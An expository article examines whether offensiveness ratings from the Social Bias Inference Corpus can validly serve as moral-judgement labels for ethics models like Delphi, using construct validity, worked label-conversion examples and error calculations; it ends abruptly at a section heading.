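# Turning crowd labels into moral judgements: is it valid to train ethics models on text annotated for another purpose?

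## What a label records and what a moral judgement claims

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that can take moral considerations into account. One approach trains a language model on people's moral judgements so that it can read a short description of an action and return a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. This training needs many examples, and some have come from datasets whose makers had asked people a different question, such as whether a social media post could offend anybody. Whether an answer to that question can serve as a moral judgement depends on what the label records.

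### How people label text

Much of the labelling happens on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers post small tasks and strangers (crowdworkers, or raters) do them for pay. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, built one widely used dataset this way, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). Workers read a post and marked on a form whether it could be considered offensive to anyone (yes, maybe or no), whether its author meant to offend, and whether it contained lewd or sexual content. Workers who saw possible offence also marked whether the post targeted a group and, if so, which group and what stereotype the post implied. Three workers in the United States or Canada labelled each of the 44,671 posts. The form had no question about whether it was wrong to write the post.

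Workers disagree for several reasons. *Deep learning from the crowd* (2026), a paper about classifying galaxies, lists mistakes, interface problems, gaps in the labelling scheme, ambiguity, and the difficulty of the item, which for language can simply mean that people hold different views. Most training methods require one label per item, so researchers aggregate the answers, usually by majority vote or by averaging. For their test data, Sap and colleagues counted "yes" and "maybe" as 1 and "no" as 0, averaged the scores, and applied a threshold of 0.5. A post that received two "maybe" answers and one "no" therefore averages 0.67 and is labelled offensive, even though nobody answered "yes".

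One gentler method, which *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces to Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each rater's reliability and the true labels together. Another keeps the proportion of votes as a "soft label", so two yeses out of three are recorded as two-thirds. The choice depends partly on how one views the raters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts treating them as noisy sensors of an objective truth with treating their differences as real differences in how people perceive and categorise things. The first view suits classifying galaxies fairly well, but it suits judging offence less well, since a lone dissenting rater may not have made a mistake.

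### What the model learns from the labels

Supervised learning fits a model to pairs of text and label. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) represents each pair as (sₙ, jₙ), where sₙ describes a situation and jₙ is a rater's response to it. Training adjusts the model to minimise −Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ), where p(j | s) is the probability the model assigns to response j given text s. The penalty for a pair is small when the model gives the rater's response a high probability, and it grows steeply as that probability approaches zero.

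A short calculation shows what this rewards. Suppose a share q of raters answer "yes" to some text, and the model gives "yes" the probability p. The average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and setting its derivative to zero gives p = q. The model does best when its output equals the share of raters who say yes. If the developers put a majority vote in place of the individual answers, the target moves. The model then estimates how likely it is that most of the raters on an item say yes, and *Perspectives in Play* (2025) accordingly describes the output of such a classifier as the probability of the majority label. With three raters per item and q = 0.8, that probability is about 0.90, so the vote has already made opinion look more settled than it is. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) objects to hard labels on roughly this ground, that they push a model into false confidence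 about ambiguous items.

A model trained on crowd labels estimates p(label | text), the probability that the people who supplied the labels would give a text a particular label. Talat and colleagues argue that, at best, such a model reproduces the answers one would have got by polling the same population when the data were collected.

A classifier's calculations don't depend on what its labels mean. If a classifier is trained on offensiveness ratings and its two outputs are renamed "wrong" and "fine", its probabilities don't change. Its accuracy doesn't change either, as long as the test labels are renamed too. A model like Delphi is slightly different because it writes its answers in words and starts from a language model trained on a great deal of other text, so it already has associations with the word "wrong". In either case, renaming the ratings adds no information about what the raters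 thought of the conduct.

### Why researchers reuse labels

Teams have several reasons to reuse existing labels. New ones are expensive, and collecting them can be hard on the workers. SBIC took about 134,000 completed forms, at three per post, and the material was unpleasant enough that Sap and colleagues limited how many posts a worker could label in a day and gave workers the details of a crisis line. Asking a new question about those posts means paying more people to read them. Reuse also makes larger datasets possible. Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million judgements, far more than most teams could commission from scratch. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adds a more philosophical reason for wanting many examples from many people, which is that they leave less to the researchers'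 own moral views than a list of principles that somebody has to choose. Existing datasets can also supply examples that are hard to find. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) drew on SBIC to bring racism and sexism into the training data. Ordinary posts contain few examples of prejudice. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic, which is why they went to offensive joke forums, hate sites and existing collections of abusive tweets. A team that wants its model to recognise bigoted remarks can avoid repeating that search by starting from such a corpus.

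### Four claims about one post

Reusing labels needs care when the new purpose calls for a different question. The *source question* is the one researchers put to the raters, and the *target claim* is the statement that someone later uses the label to support. *Label conversion* means rewriting an answer to the source question as an answer about the target claim. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral outputs, describes a conversion in which a post becomes the act of saying or posting it, and the ratings for offensiveness and lewdness determine whether that act is labelled good or bad.

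One of the examples in *Social Bias Frames* is the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners, as Sap and colleagues observe, will hear in it the suggestion that women candidates are less qualified. Suppose that somebody posts it and a rater marks it as possibly offensive. At least four claims are now in play:

1. A rater says the post could offend someone.
2. A rater thinks posting it is wrong.
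3. Most of a named population, say adults in the United States, thinks posting it is wrong.
4. Posting it is wrong.

The label records claim 1. When a model outputs "it's wrong" for a description of the post, that output appears to express claim 4. Each step from claim 1 to claim 4 needs its own justification, and the justifications are of different kinds.

Inferring the rater's view of the conduct (claim 2) from her report of possible offence (claim 1) requires evidence about what she thinks is permissible. She could answer "yes" on the form whether she thinks the remark is contemptible or thinks anyone is free to air an opinion about hiring, even one that will upset some readers. One could ask her, or show on a sample of similar posts that raters who say "could offend" nearly always say "wrong" as well.

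Going from one rater's view to the view of most people (claim 2 to claim 3) is a sampling problem, and three raters are very few. If 40% of US adults thought the post wrong, a majority of three randomly chosen adults would still call it wrong about 35% of the time. Crowdworkers are also not a random sample. This problem at least has a familiar remedy, which is to name the population, sample it properly, and ask enough people.

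However good the sample, inferring what is wrong from what most people think (claim 3 to claim 4) requires a *bridging premise*, a moral premise such as "what most members of a community condemn is wrong in that community". Anyone who relies on such a premise has to state and defend it.

Strong evidence for one step does not support the others. Ten thousand answers to the source question would give a precise estimate of how many people think the post could offend someone, but would not show how many of those people think it is wrong. The steps can also come in a different order. If developers aggregate the answers before converting them into moral judgements, their intermediate result is "most raters say this could offend someone", which is none of the four claims but is easy to mistake for claim 3.

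### Descriptive and normative claims

Claims 1 to 3 are *descriptive* because they describe what is the case, including what people say and believe. Claim 4 is *normative* because it is about how people ought to act. Moral words don't reliably show which kind a claim is. For example, "Most Americans think lying to a friend is wrong" contains the word "wrong" but is a report about Americans, which a good survey could refute. Someone can accept that report and still disagree with most Americans about lying.

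A short verdict such as "it's wrong" can be read as a moral claim or as a description of what annotators think. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, contrasts "you should do your homework" with "these annotators think doing homework is good". A model trained on the annotators' answers has evidence for the second sentence, but its output looks like the first. Jiang and colleagues intend the descriptive reading, and release the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' judgements without endorsing them as correct, but a user who types in a dilemma and gets back "it's wrong" doesn't see that qualification.

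### Construct validity

Psychologists and educational testers have long asked whether a number measures what it is meant to measure, a question they call *construct validity*. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socio-economic status, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as test answers or income. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that early testers called a test valid for whatever it predicted, which works when there is an outcome to check against. Testers introduced construct validity for attributes that have no single outcome of this kind, and moral wrongness is surely one of them.

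The psychologist Samuel Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test that produced it. The same ratings can therefore be good evidence for one interpretation and poor evidence for another. Sap and colleagues had in mind tools that flag potentially harmful posts or help people as they write, and asking about possible offence is sensible for that purpose. Converting the labels into moral judgements keeps the ratings but changes their interpretation, so any validation they had for their first use does not automatically carry over.

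Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to machine learning, where they found that researchers tend to run constructs together with the stand-ins used to measure them. One of their examples concerns models that select US patients for extra care. Many of these models used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Cost also depends on access to care, however, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had had very different costs. Of the patients whom one such model selected, only 18% were Black. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, which a researcher supports with several sorts of evidence. The main ones are:

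- *Content validity*: the measure takes in all of the construct and nothing that lies outside it.
- *Convergent validity*: the results agree with other measures of the same construct that have already proved sound.
- *Discriminant validity*: the results do not follow some other construct more closely than the two are really related.
- *Predictive validity*: the results help to predict related facts that played no part in making the measure.
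- *Consequential validity*: the effects of acting on the results are ones that people can accept.

Jacobs and Wallach also list face validity, whether the results look plausible at all, and hypothesis validity, whether the results support substantive hypotheses about the construct. They distinguish predictive validity from the routine machine learning practice of testing a model on held-out examples from the same dataset, though the two are easy to confuse. If every label in the dataset answers the source question, success on held-out labels shows that the model predicts answers to that question.

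Messick names two main ways a measure can fail, and an offensiveness rating used as a measure of wrongness can fail in both. It can leave out part of the construct, wrongness, as when a post reveals a friend's secret in polite words and raters don't find it offensive. It can also vary with things unrelated to wrongness, such as a rater's sensitivity to swearing. Finding out how often either happens requires data.

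*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out a sequence in which researchers start with a loose background concept, narrow it to a systematised one, design an instrument for that, and only then take measurements. Conversion changes this order, because the measurements already exist when someone chooses the concept. People may also disagree fundamentally about the concept itself. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct for this reason, and they advise researchers to state which understanding they are measuring. For moral labels, that choice affects how the labels can be validated. A researcher who wants to measure what most US adults think of an act can check converted labels against a well-run survey on exactly that question. But if the target is whether the act is wrong, testing convergent validity requires an established measure of wrongness, and there is none that all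 sides would accept.

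## How offensiveness ratings became moral labels in Delphi

The Commonsense Norm Bank contains 28,242 items that began as workers' answers on the SBIC form. Before Delphi was trained on them, these answers about possible offence became statements that an act is bad. Most of the steps in this conversion are documented, though some lack detail.

### What the workers saw

Sap and colleagues gathered 44,671 posts. About 16,700 came from three Twitter datasets that other researchers had built to study toxic or abusive language. About 13,900 came from Reddit forums for offensive jokes, chiefly r/darkJokes, and about 12,000 from hate communities such as Stormfront, Gab and r/Incels. The other 2,000 or so were microaggressions (slights that are often subtle) from an existing Reddit collection. Sap and colleagues write in the dataset card that they included some innocuous posts for balance and looked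 for posts that made sense on their own, leaving out tweets that were replies, for example.

The form showed a worker the post and the name of the site it came from. The first question was "Could this post be considered offensive, disrespectful, or toxic to anyone/someone?" The worker could choose "Yes, this could be offensive", "Maybe, I'm not sure", "No, this is harmless" or "I don't understand the post".

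The "anyone" wording sets a low bar, since one person who might take offence is enough for a "yes". Sap and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that it catches more of the offensive posts. The "no" answer is worded a little oddly, since it calls the post harmless, which is not quite the opposite of offensive.

Workers then answered questions about the author's intent and about sexual content. The instructions for the intent question gave offensive jokes, insults, personal attacks and profanity as examples. Those for the other question were to count euphemism and double entendre as sexual content.

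| Question | Answers | Share of positive answers | Agreement between pairs of workers | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the post be offensive to anyone? | yes, maybe, no | 44.8% | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the author mean to offend? | definitely, probably, probably not, definitely not | 43.4% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Does the post contain or allude to sexual content? | yes, maybe, no | 7.9% | 94% | 0.62 |

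The agreement figures need some care. Two workers gave the same answer about sexual content 94% of the time, but such posts were rare. Two people who answered at random, saying "yes" 7.9% of the time, would already agree about 85% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is roughly

α = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the agreement observed and E is the agreement one would expect by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. For offensiveness, E = 0.448² + 0.552² ≈ 0.5054, and (0.76 − 0.5054) / (1 − 0.5054) ≈ 0.51, which matches the reported figure. Averaged over all the questions, alpha was 0.45, and Sap and colleagues point out that an earlier study of hate speech managed only 0.22. Still, two workers disagreed about offensiveness roughly one time in four. Anyone who converts these labels into moral verdicts inherits that disagreement, and it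 is disagreement about offence, before the question of wrongness has even come up.

### From three answers to one

SBIC lists each worker's answers separately, as numbers. For offensiveness and sexual content, Sap and colleagues code "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. For intent, they code the four possible answers as 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0.

Whether a post counts as offensive can depend on how these answers are combined. Under the rule that Sap and colleagues used for their test data, two "maybes" and a "no" make a post offensive. Averaging the released numbers gives the same post a score of 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5. Since annotators were asked whether *anyone* could take offence, the most fitting rule would arguably be to count a post as offensive if a single annotator answered "yes". This would catch posts that both kinds of averaging miss.

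It isn't clear which rule Delphi's developers used. In describing the conversion, they mention posts "with offensive or lewd implications", but they don't give a threshold or say how they treated a "maybe" or a split among the three workers.

### From a post to a verdict

Three versions of the paper describe the conversion. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues first described it in *Delphi* (2021) and revised the paper under the title *Can Machines Learn Morality?* in 2022. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a further version in 2025. The procedure seems to be the same in all three, though the description changes.

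Delphi takes as input a description of something a person does, so Jiang and colleagues first turned each post into an action by putting "saying" or "posting" in front of the text. The remark about hiring women became "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women".

The action then gets one of the three classes used in the part of the Norm Bank that holds the SBIC items: good, bad or *discretionary*, a neutral class for things that people may decide for themselves. If the post is offensive or lewd, the action is bad. This rule does not depend on intent or on the workers' notes about which group a post targets and what stereotype it implies.

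The "or" makes the rule broader than it may look. *Social Bias Frames* includes a table of sample posts with their annotations. In one post, somebody crudely says that they badly want sex, and the annotations mark it as lewd but neither offensive nor meant to offend. The annotations mark a joke about not being able to pronounce Korean artists' names as offensive but not intended to be. The rule classes posting either of these as bad, along with sending somebody a string of deliberate insults, even though the annotation form distinguished all three.

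Finally, each item needs a written verdict, because Delphi answers with a short phrase as well as a class. SBIC's workers never wrote moral verdicts, so Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of phrases expressing offensiveness or lewdness and sampled one for each item. One post may therefore have a harsher verdict than another even if the workers didn't judge it to be worse.

Jiang and colleagues print one SBIC item in full, in two forms:

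- **As an action:** "Posting guys, I beat cancer patients". The verdict is "It's bad".
- **As a question:** "Is it good to say guys, I beat cancer patients?" The verdict is again "It's bad".

The post reads as a joke that begins like news of a recovery and turns into a confession of assault with the last word. Neither form puts the post in quotation marks, so only the verb before it shows that the act being judged is posting the sentence, not hitting patients. Since "it's bad" is a reasonable verdict on both acts, an example like this gives the model little reason to learn the difference.

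The change in what the rating means is clearest in the question form. Workers were asked whether the post could be offensive to anyone. In the Norm Bank, their answers are the basis for replying "It's bad" to "Is it good to say ...?", although they were never asked that question.

The conversion also removes some of the setting. The workers could see which site a post came from, and a joke on r/darkJokes reaches people who went there for dark jokes. The converted example has no forum, audience or speaker. Jiang and colleagues add a sentence or two of context to many items from their other sources, but not to their SBIC examples. Sap and colleagues preferred self-contained posts, so fewer of them depend on an earlier message for their meaning. This probably limits the damage, but it can't make up for not knowing who was speaking or to whom.

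### What became of the inoffensive posts

It is less clear how posts that were neither offensive nor lewd were labelled. In the 2021 version, Jiang and colleagues write that offensive or lewd posts "have the bad categorical label and vice versa". "Vice versa" most naturally means that the other posts were labelled good. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, the study of Delphi's outputs mentioned earlier, also gives good and bad as the two outcomes. But there were three classes, so a post that wasn't bad could equally have been labelled discretionary.

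The 2022 version keeps "vice versa". In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues write that posts with or without such implications receive "binary classifications". This means there are two classes, but the wording doesn't specify what they are.

Neither the published examples nor the public code shows which verdict an inoffensive SBIC post would get from a list of phrases "expressing offensiveness or lewdness". The examples are all posts that count as bad, and the papers give the verdicts on SBIC items as "it's bad" and, in 2025, "problematic". *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, the project's code repository by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, contains training and evaluation scripts and a datasheet, and researchers can request the Norm Bank itself through a form. The repository's guide lists no script for converting SBIC and no list of handwritten verdicts.

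This gap in the documentation affects what Delphi learns. Another sample post in *Social Bias Frames* is a tweet praising a new Kendrick Lamar video, with a swear word for emphasis. Annotators answered "no" for offence, intent and lewdness. If such posts are labelled discretionary, Delphi learns that posting the tweet is up to the person who posts it, but if they are labelled good, it learns that posting the tweet is morally good, even though the annotators only judged it harmless. Delphi's two-way accuracy score can't reveal which of these happened, because Jiang and colleagues merge the good and discretionary classes when they calculate it.

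The "good" reading is the more likely one, given the wording, but nobody should rest much on it without looking at the data.

### How much of the Norm Bank comes from SBIC

Jiang and colleagues built the Norm Bank from five existing datasets. The counts below combine the figures in their 2022 version.

| Source | What it contains | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 | 86.7% |
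| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 | 8.6% |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 | 1.7% |
| SBIC | Social media posts | 28,242 | 1.7% |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut scenarios | 20,948 | 1.3% |

About one Norm Bank item in 59 comes from SBIC. There are also far fewer of these items than the 44,671 posts in the original corpus. Even if every item used a different post, some 16,000 posts were left out of the Norm Bank, and the account of the conversion doesn't explain why.

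Jiang and colleagues started from Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that had already had further training on questions about everyday common sense, such as what is likely to happen next in a story. They then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for 400,000 updates with 16 examples in each, somewhat more than four passes through the training portion. That portion includes 22,426 of the SBIC items, and the other SBIC items are for validation and testing.

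The model learns to produce the class and the verdict together from a description of an action. A marker at the start of the input shows whether it contains a single item or a pair of actions to compare, but no marker shows which dataset the item came from. The model therefore has no direct way to distinguish a "bad" that began as a rating of offensiveness from a "bad" that began as somebody's opinion of an action, even if the two labels mean quite different things.

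A model's answer depends heavily on the training examples that resemble the input. SBIC is only 1.7% of the data, but it could supply much of the relevant evidence for inputs that begin with "saying" or "posting" and continue with a slur or a cruel joke. For most inputs, it probably doesn't matter much. A question about ignoring a phone call, for example, has plenty of closer matches in Social Chemistry.

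The size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2022 version, Jiang and colleagues report several *ablations*, experiments in which they change one ingredient and retrain the model. They vary the starting model, the amount of data and the complexity of the examples, but not the mix of sources. They also find that Delphi is a better starting point for a hate speech detector than Unicorn, which they credit to Delphi having learned moral norms. That may be so, but Delphi was also trained on thousands of SBIC posts, many of them hateful, with labels that depend on whether the posts are offensive, and some of the advantage could come from that. Training a version of Delphi without SBIC would test this.

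### Why the developers included SBIC

The developers wanted to keep Delphi from making racist and sexist judgements, and state this aim more directly in each version. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues write that SBIC "aims to alleviate" stereotypes about underrepresented groups, and that adding it was part of a considerable effort to reduce Delphi's biases against them. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues name racism and sexism, and add that top-down goals toward equity can guide the choice of descriptive examples. They use "top-down" to describe an approach that starts from moral principles rather than people's judgements of cases.

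In 2025, Jiang and colleagues said they included the data "to explicitly counter social biases". Their example was teaching Delphi that it is "problematic" to say that we should not lower our standards "just to hire women". (The remark in *Social Bias Frames* is about hiring "more women" and does not include the word "just".) They added that Delphi is still not immune to such biases.

The aim is reasonable, and a dataset full of prejudiced posts is an obvious place to look for help, but the conversion rule fits the aim rather loosely. SBIC's workers answered a question about whether a post targets a group, and about half of their answers were positive. Jiang and colleagues could have used those answers, along with the workers' notes on which group was targeted, to pick out racist and sexist posts. Offensiveness and lewdness cover much more, such as insults to one person and talk about sex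 that demeans nobody. The cancer joke they printed as an example has nothing to do with race or sex.

There is a better reason to include the inoffensive posts, though the developers don't give it. If every training item that began with "saying" were labelled bad, the model might learn that saying anything is bad. Some contrast is necessary, but the contrasting posts didn't have to be labelled "good". Labelling them "discretionary" would have provided the contrast while making a weaker claim about each post.

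The aim is also slightly at odds with how the developers describe the Norm Bank as a whole. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues write that it inherits the crowdworkers' judgements "as is", and that they did not tailor its contents to their own values. In 2025, they describe all five sources as datasets of human moral judgements. There is nothing wrong with adding SBIC in the hope of a less racist model, since one can choose a dataset for moral reasons and still report its labels faithfully. But for these 28,242 items, the developers added a moral judgement that the crowdworkers had not made, by deciding that an offensive or lewd post counts as a bad action and writing the verdicts themselves. They may well have decided correctly in most cases, since few people would defend the typical post from Stormfront.

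## Why "offensive" does not mean "wrong", and "inoffensive" does not mean "good"

Converting "this could offend someone" to "posting this is wrong" does little harm for the worst posts in SBIC, because nearly everyone would accept both judgements. It causes problems for the other posts because it makes several changes at once, and each is invalid for a different kind of post.

### From possible offence to a general verdict

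If a church posts "From June we will marry same-sex couples", a rater asked whether this could offend anyone should answer yes, since some churchgoers will mind. She may be delighted by the news herself. Her answer predicts how other people will react, but converting it to the label "it's bad" turns it into a moral judgement that she would reject.

Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026), in *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, give some idea of how much can offend someone. They wrote 2,532 sentences about how a person relates to 212 controversial topics, such as guns and pornography. One example is "(S)he approves of consuming pornography". None of the sentences contained an insult or a word of criticism. Americans from four groups (committed Christians, conservatives, liberals and ecologically conscious people) imagined overhearing a sentence about a friend who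 shared their values, and said whether they found it offensive. Five people from each group rated each sentence, and the majority answer was used.

Each group found between 24% and 29% of the sentences offensive. But 1,339 sentences, or 53%, offended at least one group, and only 152, or 6%, offended all four. SBIC's question about "anyone" measures something like the 53%. A rater who knew all four groups well would have to answer "yes" to more than half of these neutrally worded sentences, including many that bothered neither her nor most people she knows.

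In these results, sentences saying that the friend favoured something tended to offend groups that disliked it, and sentences saying that the friend opposed something tended to offend groups that liked it. So the offence did come from people's moral views, at least in part. But those views may be about a different act from the one that the converted label condemns. A Christian who is offended to hear that her friend is a keen supporter of pornography is condemning pornography. Whether it was wrong to *say* this about the friend is a separate question, which depends on whether it's true and who was listening, among other things.

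### From a text to an act

SBIC's workers rated texts, but right and wrong apply to what people do, and people can do very different things with the same text. Suppose a woman receives a racist message and posts it, with the sender's name, to warn others. The words are still offensive, but many people would think she was right to post them. Or suppose a man posts "Happy 40th birthday to my colleague Anna!" after promising Anna to keep her age secret. Nobody would mark that text as offensive, but he shouldn't have posted it.

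Putting "saying" or "posting" in front of a text doesn't supply the facts, such as the promise to Anna, that usually decide whether the act is wrong. The choice of verb also matters, since saying a crude joke to one's husband is quite different from posting it on an employer's page.

### Lewdness and intent

Under the conversion rule, a lewd post is bad even if nobody finds it offensive. Sap and colleagues asked about lewdness because they describe sexual references as an important part of what many cultures, especially in the United States, treat as potentially offensive. But they asked annotators only whether a post contained or alluded to sexual content, which is also true of a clinic's post on how to use a condom or a flirtatious message between spouses.

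Of the three main questions on the form, workers agreed most on the one about lewdness, probably because it requires the least judgement. Sap and colleagues suspect that a model can often answer it correctly by matching words with sexual connotations. A developer who looks only at agreement might therefore think the lewdness labels are the soundest part of the data, even though they have the weakest connection with wrongdoing.

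Jiang and colleagues could reply that they never meant "bad" in a narrow moral sense. In the 2025 version of their paper, they side with psychologists who deny that there is a coherent line between moral norms and social conventions, so they include judgements of both kinds. On this view, talking about sex in the wrong company is bad in much the way that talking loudly in a library is. This position is reasonable, and it makes the treatment of lewd posts easier to defend. But conventions depend on the setting even more than morals do, and a lewd joke breaks no convention on a forum for lewd jokes, so the position doesn't justify the rule.

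The conversion also ignores what workers thought about the author's intent. *COBRA Frames* (2023), a study of how context affects the harm statements do, treats intent as crucial to understanding whether a statement is offensive or harmful. Intent surely matters to moral judgement too, but it isn't obvious how much leaving it out matters here. Carelessly repeating a slur, for example, can be wrong even if the person meant no harm, and intent then bears more on how much to blame them than on whether the act was wrong. SBIC's workers gave positive answers about offence and about intent almost equally often. If they gave both for mostly the same posts, using the intent answers would have changed few labels, but the overall rates can't show whether they did.

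The loss is clearest for honest mistakes. Wiegand and colleagues point out that people can offend someone because they don't know what that person believes. A newcomer might wish a Jehovah's Witness a happy birthday, not knowing that Witnesses don't celebrate birthdays. A rater who knows this could truthfully mark the greeting as possibly offensive, but would hardly call it wrong.

### Who is speaking, and to whom

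On the SBIC form, workers who thought a post referred to a minority group also had to say whether its author seemed to belong to that group, but the conversion does not use their answers. Sap and colleagues included the question because a speaker's identity changes how people take a remark, as with reclaimed slurs or self-deprecating jokes. Workers answered "yes" only 4.6% of the time, and their agreement was little better than chance (α = 0.17), perhaps because they had to guess a stranger's identity from a line or two.

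*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) found that judgements of harm can depend heavily on the speaker. Annotators read posts containing reclaimed slurs and judged whether each was harmful, first supposing that the author belonged to the group in question and then that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author was an insider and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. Even for outsiders, they were less likely to judge a post harmful if it quoted, discussed or argued against a slur. "Harmful" doesn't mean the same as "wrong", but moral judgements of these posts very likely depend on the speaker too. A converted item doesn't specify a speaker, so it can have only one verdict, and for posts like these either verdict would be incorrect for many possible authors.

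Irony causes a similar problem. Sap and colleagues print an SBIC post whose author claims to dislike all-female casts but never to have noticed the hundreds of films with no women in them. The post most naturally reads as mockery of people who complain about such casts. The annotators recorded that it implies women aren't good actors and can't play leading roles, though they may have been describing the attitude it mocks. Annotators answered the question about stereotypes only if they had marked a post as possibly offensive, so at least one of them must have marked this one that way. A reader who knew the author would probably see the joke, and might think it a good thing to post.

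Talat and colleagues lean towards the view that one cannot judge acts from short texts at all, and cite an experiment in which people's choices in a moral dilemma changed with the medium. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Twenty participants read a description, and 20 others stood on a simulated bridge in a virtual reality headset and could push the man with a joystick. Of the readers, 20% said that pushing him was morally acceptable and 10% said that they would do it, while 70% of the participants in virtual reality pushed him.

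This gap is striking, but it bears only indirectly on converted labels. The groups were small, so the percentages stand for 4, 2 and 14 people. More importantly, the readers answered questions, while the others acted under time pressure, with virtual people shouting for help. Francis and colleagues conclude that moral action and moral judgement may be separate constructs, so someone who pushes the man may still think it wrong.

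The size of the gap also varies. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, lists later footbridge studies with much smaller differences, such as 54% against 41% and 43% against 30.8%, though a second experiment by Francis and colleagues found 63.3% against 10%. In one study of driving dilemmas, seeing a realistic scene rather than reading a text made little difference. A social media post also loses less than a footbridge dilemma does when a rater reads it on a screen, because it was already text on a screen. But the rater doesn't know the people involved, and the studies of slurs are better evidence for how much that matters.

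### Dialect

Some varieties of English use words that outsiders find rude. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a tweet in African American English about a woman's obsession with her boyfriend, which uses two words that would be insults from other speakers. The tweet was friendly enough, but it was labelled offensive in an earlier dataset by Davidson and colleagues. SBIC took 3,008 of its posts from that dataset, although SBIC's own workers labelled them again.

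Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that such labels are common enough to affect models. Classifiers they trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all predicted abuse more often for African American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a popular toxicity model and found that its average score was 1.8 times higher for text in that dialect than for standard American English.

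A gap of this kind doesn't prove bias on its own, because two collections of tweets may differ in content as well as dialect. A further experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues provides stronger evidence. When they told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The wording was the same, so at least some of the original ratings must have come from not knowing the speaker's dialect.

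In a moderation tool, such an error removes people's harmless posts. After conversion, the same rating becomes a judgement that a person did something bad by talking the way her friends and family do. Few items in the Norm Bank may be affected, since fewer than 10% of SBIC's posts show signs of African American English. Sap and colleagues warned of this risk when they released SBIC, and advised researchers to consider dialect and identity biases before deploying anything based on it.

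### From "not offensive" to approval

The conversion also mislabels some inoffensive posts. A man who has no concert tickets might post "Two tickets for Saturday's concert, £40 each, message me". No rater would mark this as offensive or lewd, so the conversion would label it "good" or "discretionary", and either label would be incorrect.

People online often do wrong in polite language, for example by posting rumours they know to be false or photographs they promised not to share. Workers have nowhere to record this on a form about offence, intent to offend and sex. The "no" answer to the offence question also describes the post as "harmless", but a worker who sees only the text cannot know whether it is.

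Asking raters directly whether it was wrong to post the text would help only when they can recognise the wrong from the text alone, such as when a post gives out a stranger's home address. They still couldn't identify the ticket seller who has no tickets, because his post would read the same if he had them. Raters would need facts that the text doesn't contain, however the question was worded.

### An invented example with 1,000 posts

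Some made-up numbers show how these errors add up. Suppose that raters mark 400 of 1,000 posts as offensive. The same raters then say whether it was wrong to post each one, and the answers come out like this:

| | Wrong to post | Not wrong to post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Not offensive | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

A developer who has only the offensiveness ratings would label the 400 offensive posts as wrong and the other 600 as acceptable. This mislabels the 120 posts that are offensive but not wrong and the 30 that are wrong but not offensive, for a total of 150 errors, or 15%. The rate of wrongdoing is 40% according to the converted labels, compared with 31% according to the raters' own answers.

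The 120 posts wrongly added and the 30 wrongly left out partly cancel, so 150 errors produce an overestimate of only 90 posts. With 120 errors in each direction, the overall rate would have been exactly right even though 240 labels were wrong. A plausible overall rate is therefore no evidence that the individual labels are sound.

The count of 150 errors also favours the conversion, because it assumes the developer labels the other 600 posts only as acceptable. If the developer labels them good, many of the 570 also become errors, because few raters would say that it is good to post about the weather.

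The pattern of errors depends heavily on the mix of posts. Suppose the developer applies the same method to an ordinary feed where only 100 posts in 1,000 are offensive, and the proportions within each row stay the same. Then 70 of the 100 offensive posts are wrong, and so are 45 of the 900 inoffensive ones. The converted labels give a rate of wrongdoing of 10%, below the true rate of 11.5%. They also miss 45 of the 115 wrong posts, or 39%, whereas in the first sample they missed 30 of 310, or about 10%. SBIC resembles the first sample because its makers sought out offensive material. Checking converted labels on SBIC alone would therefore make inoffensive wrongdoing look like a minor problem.

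### Why more data does not remove the error

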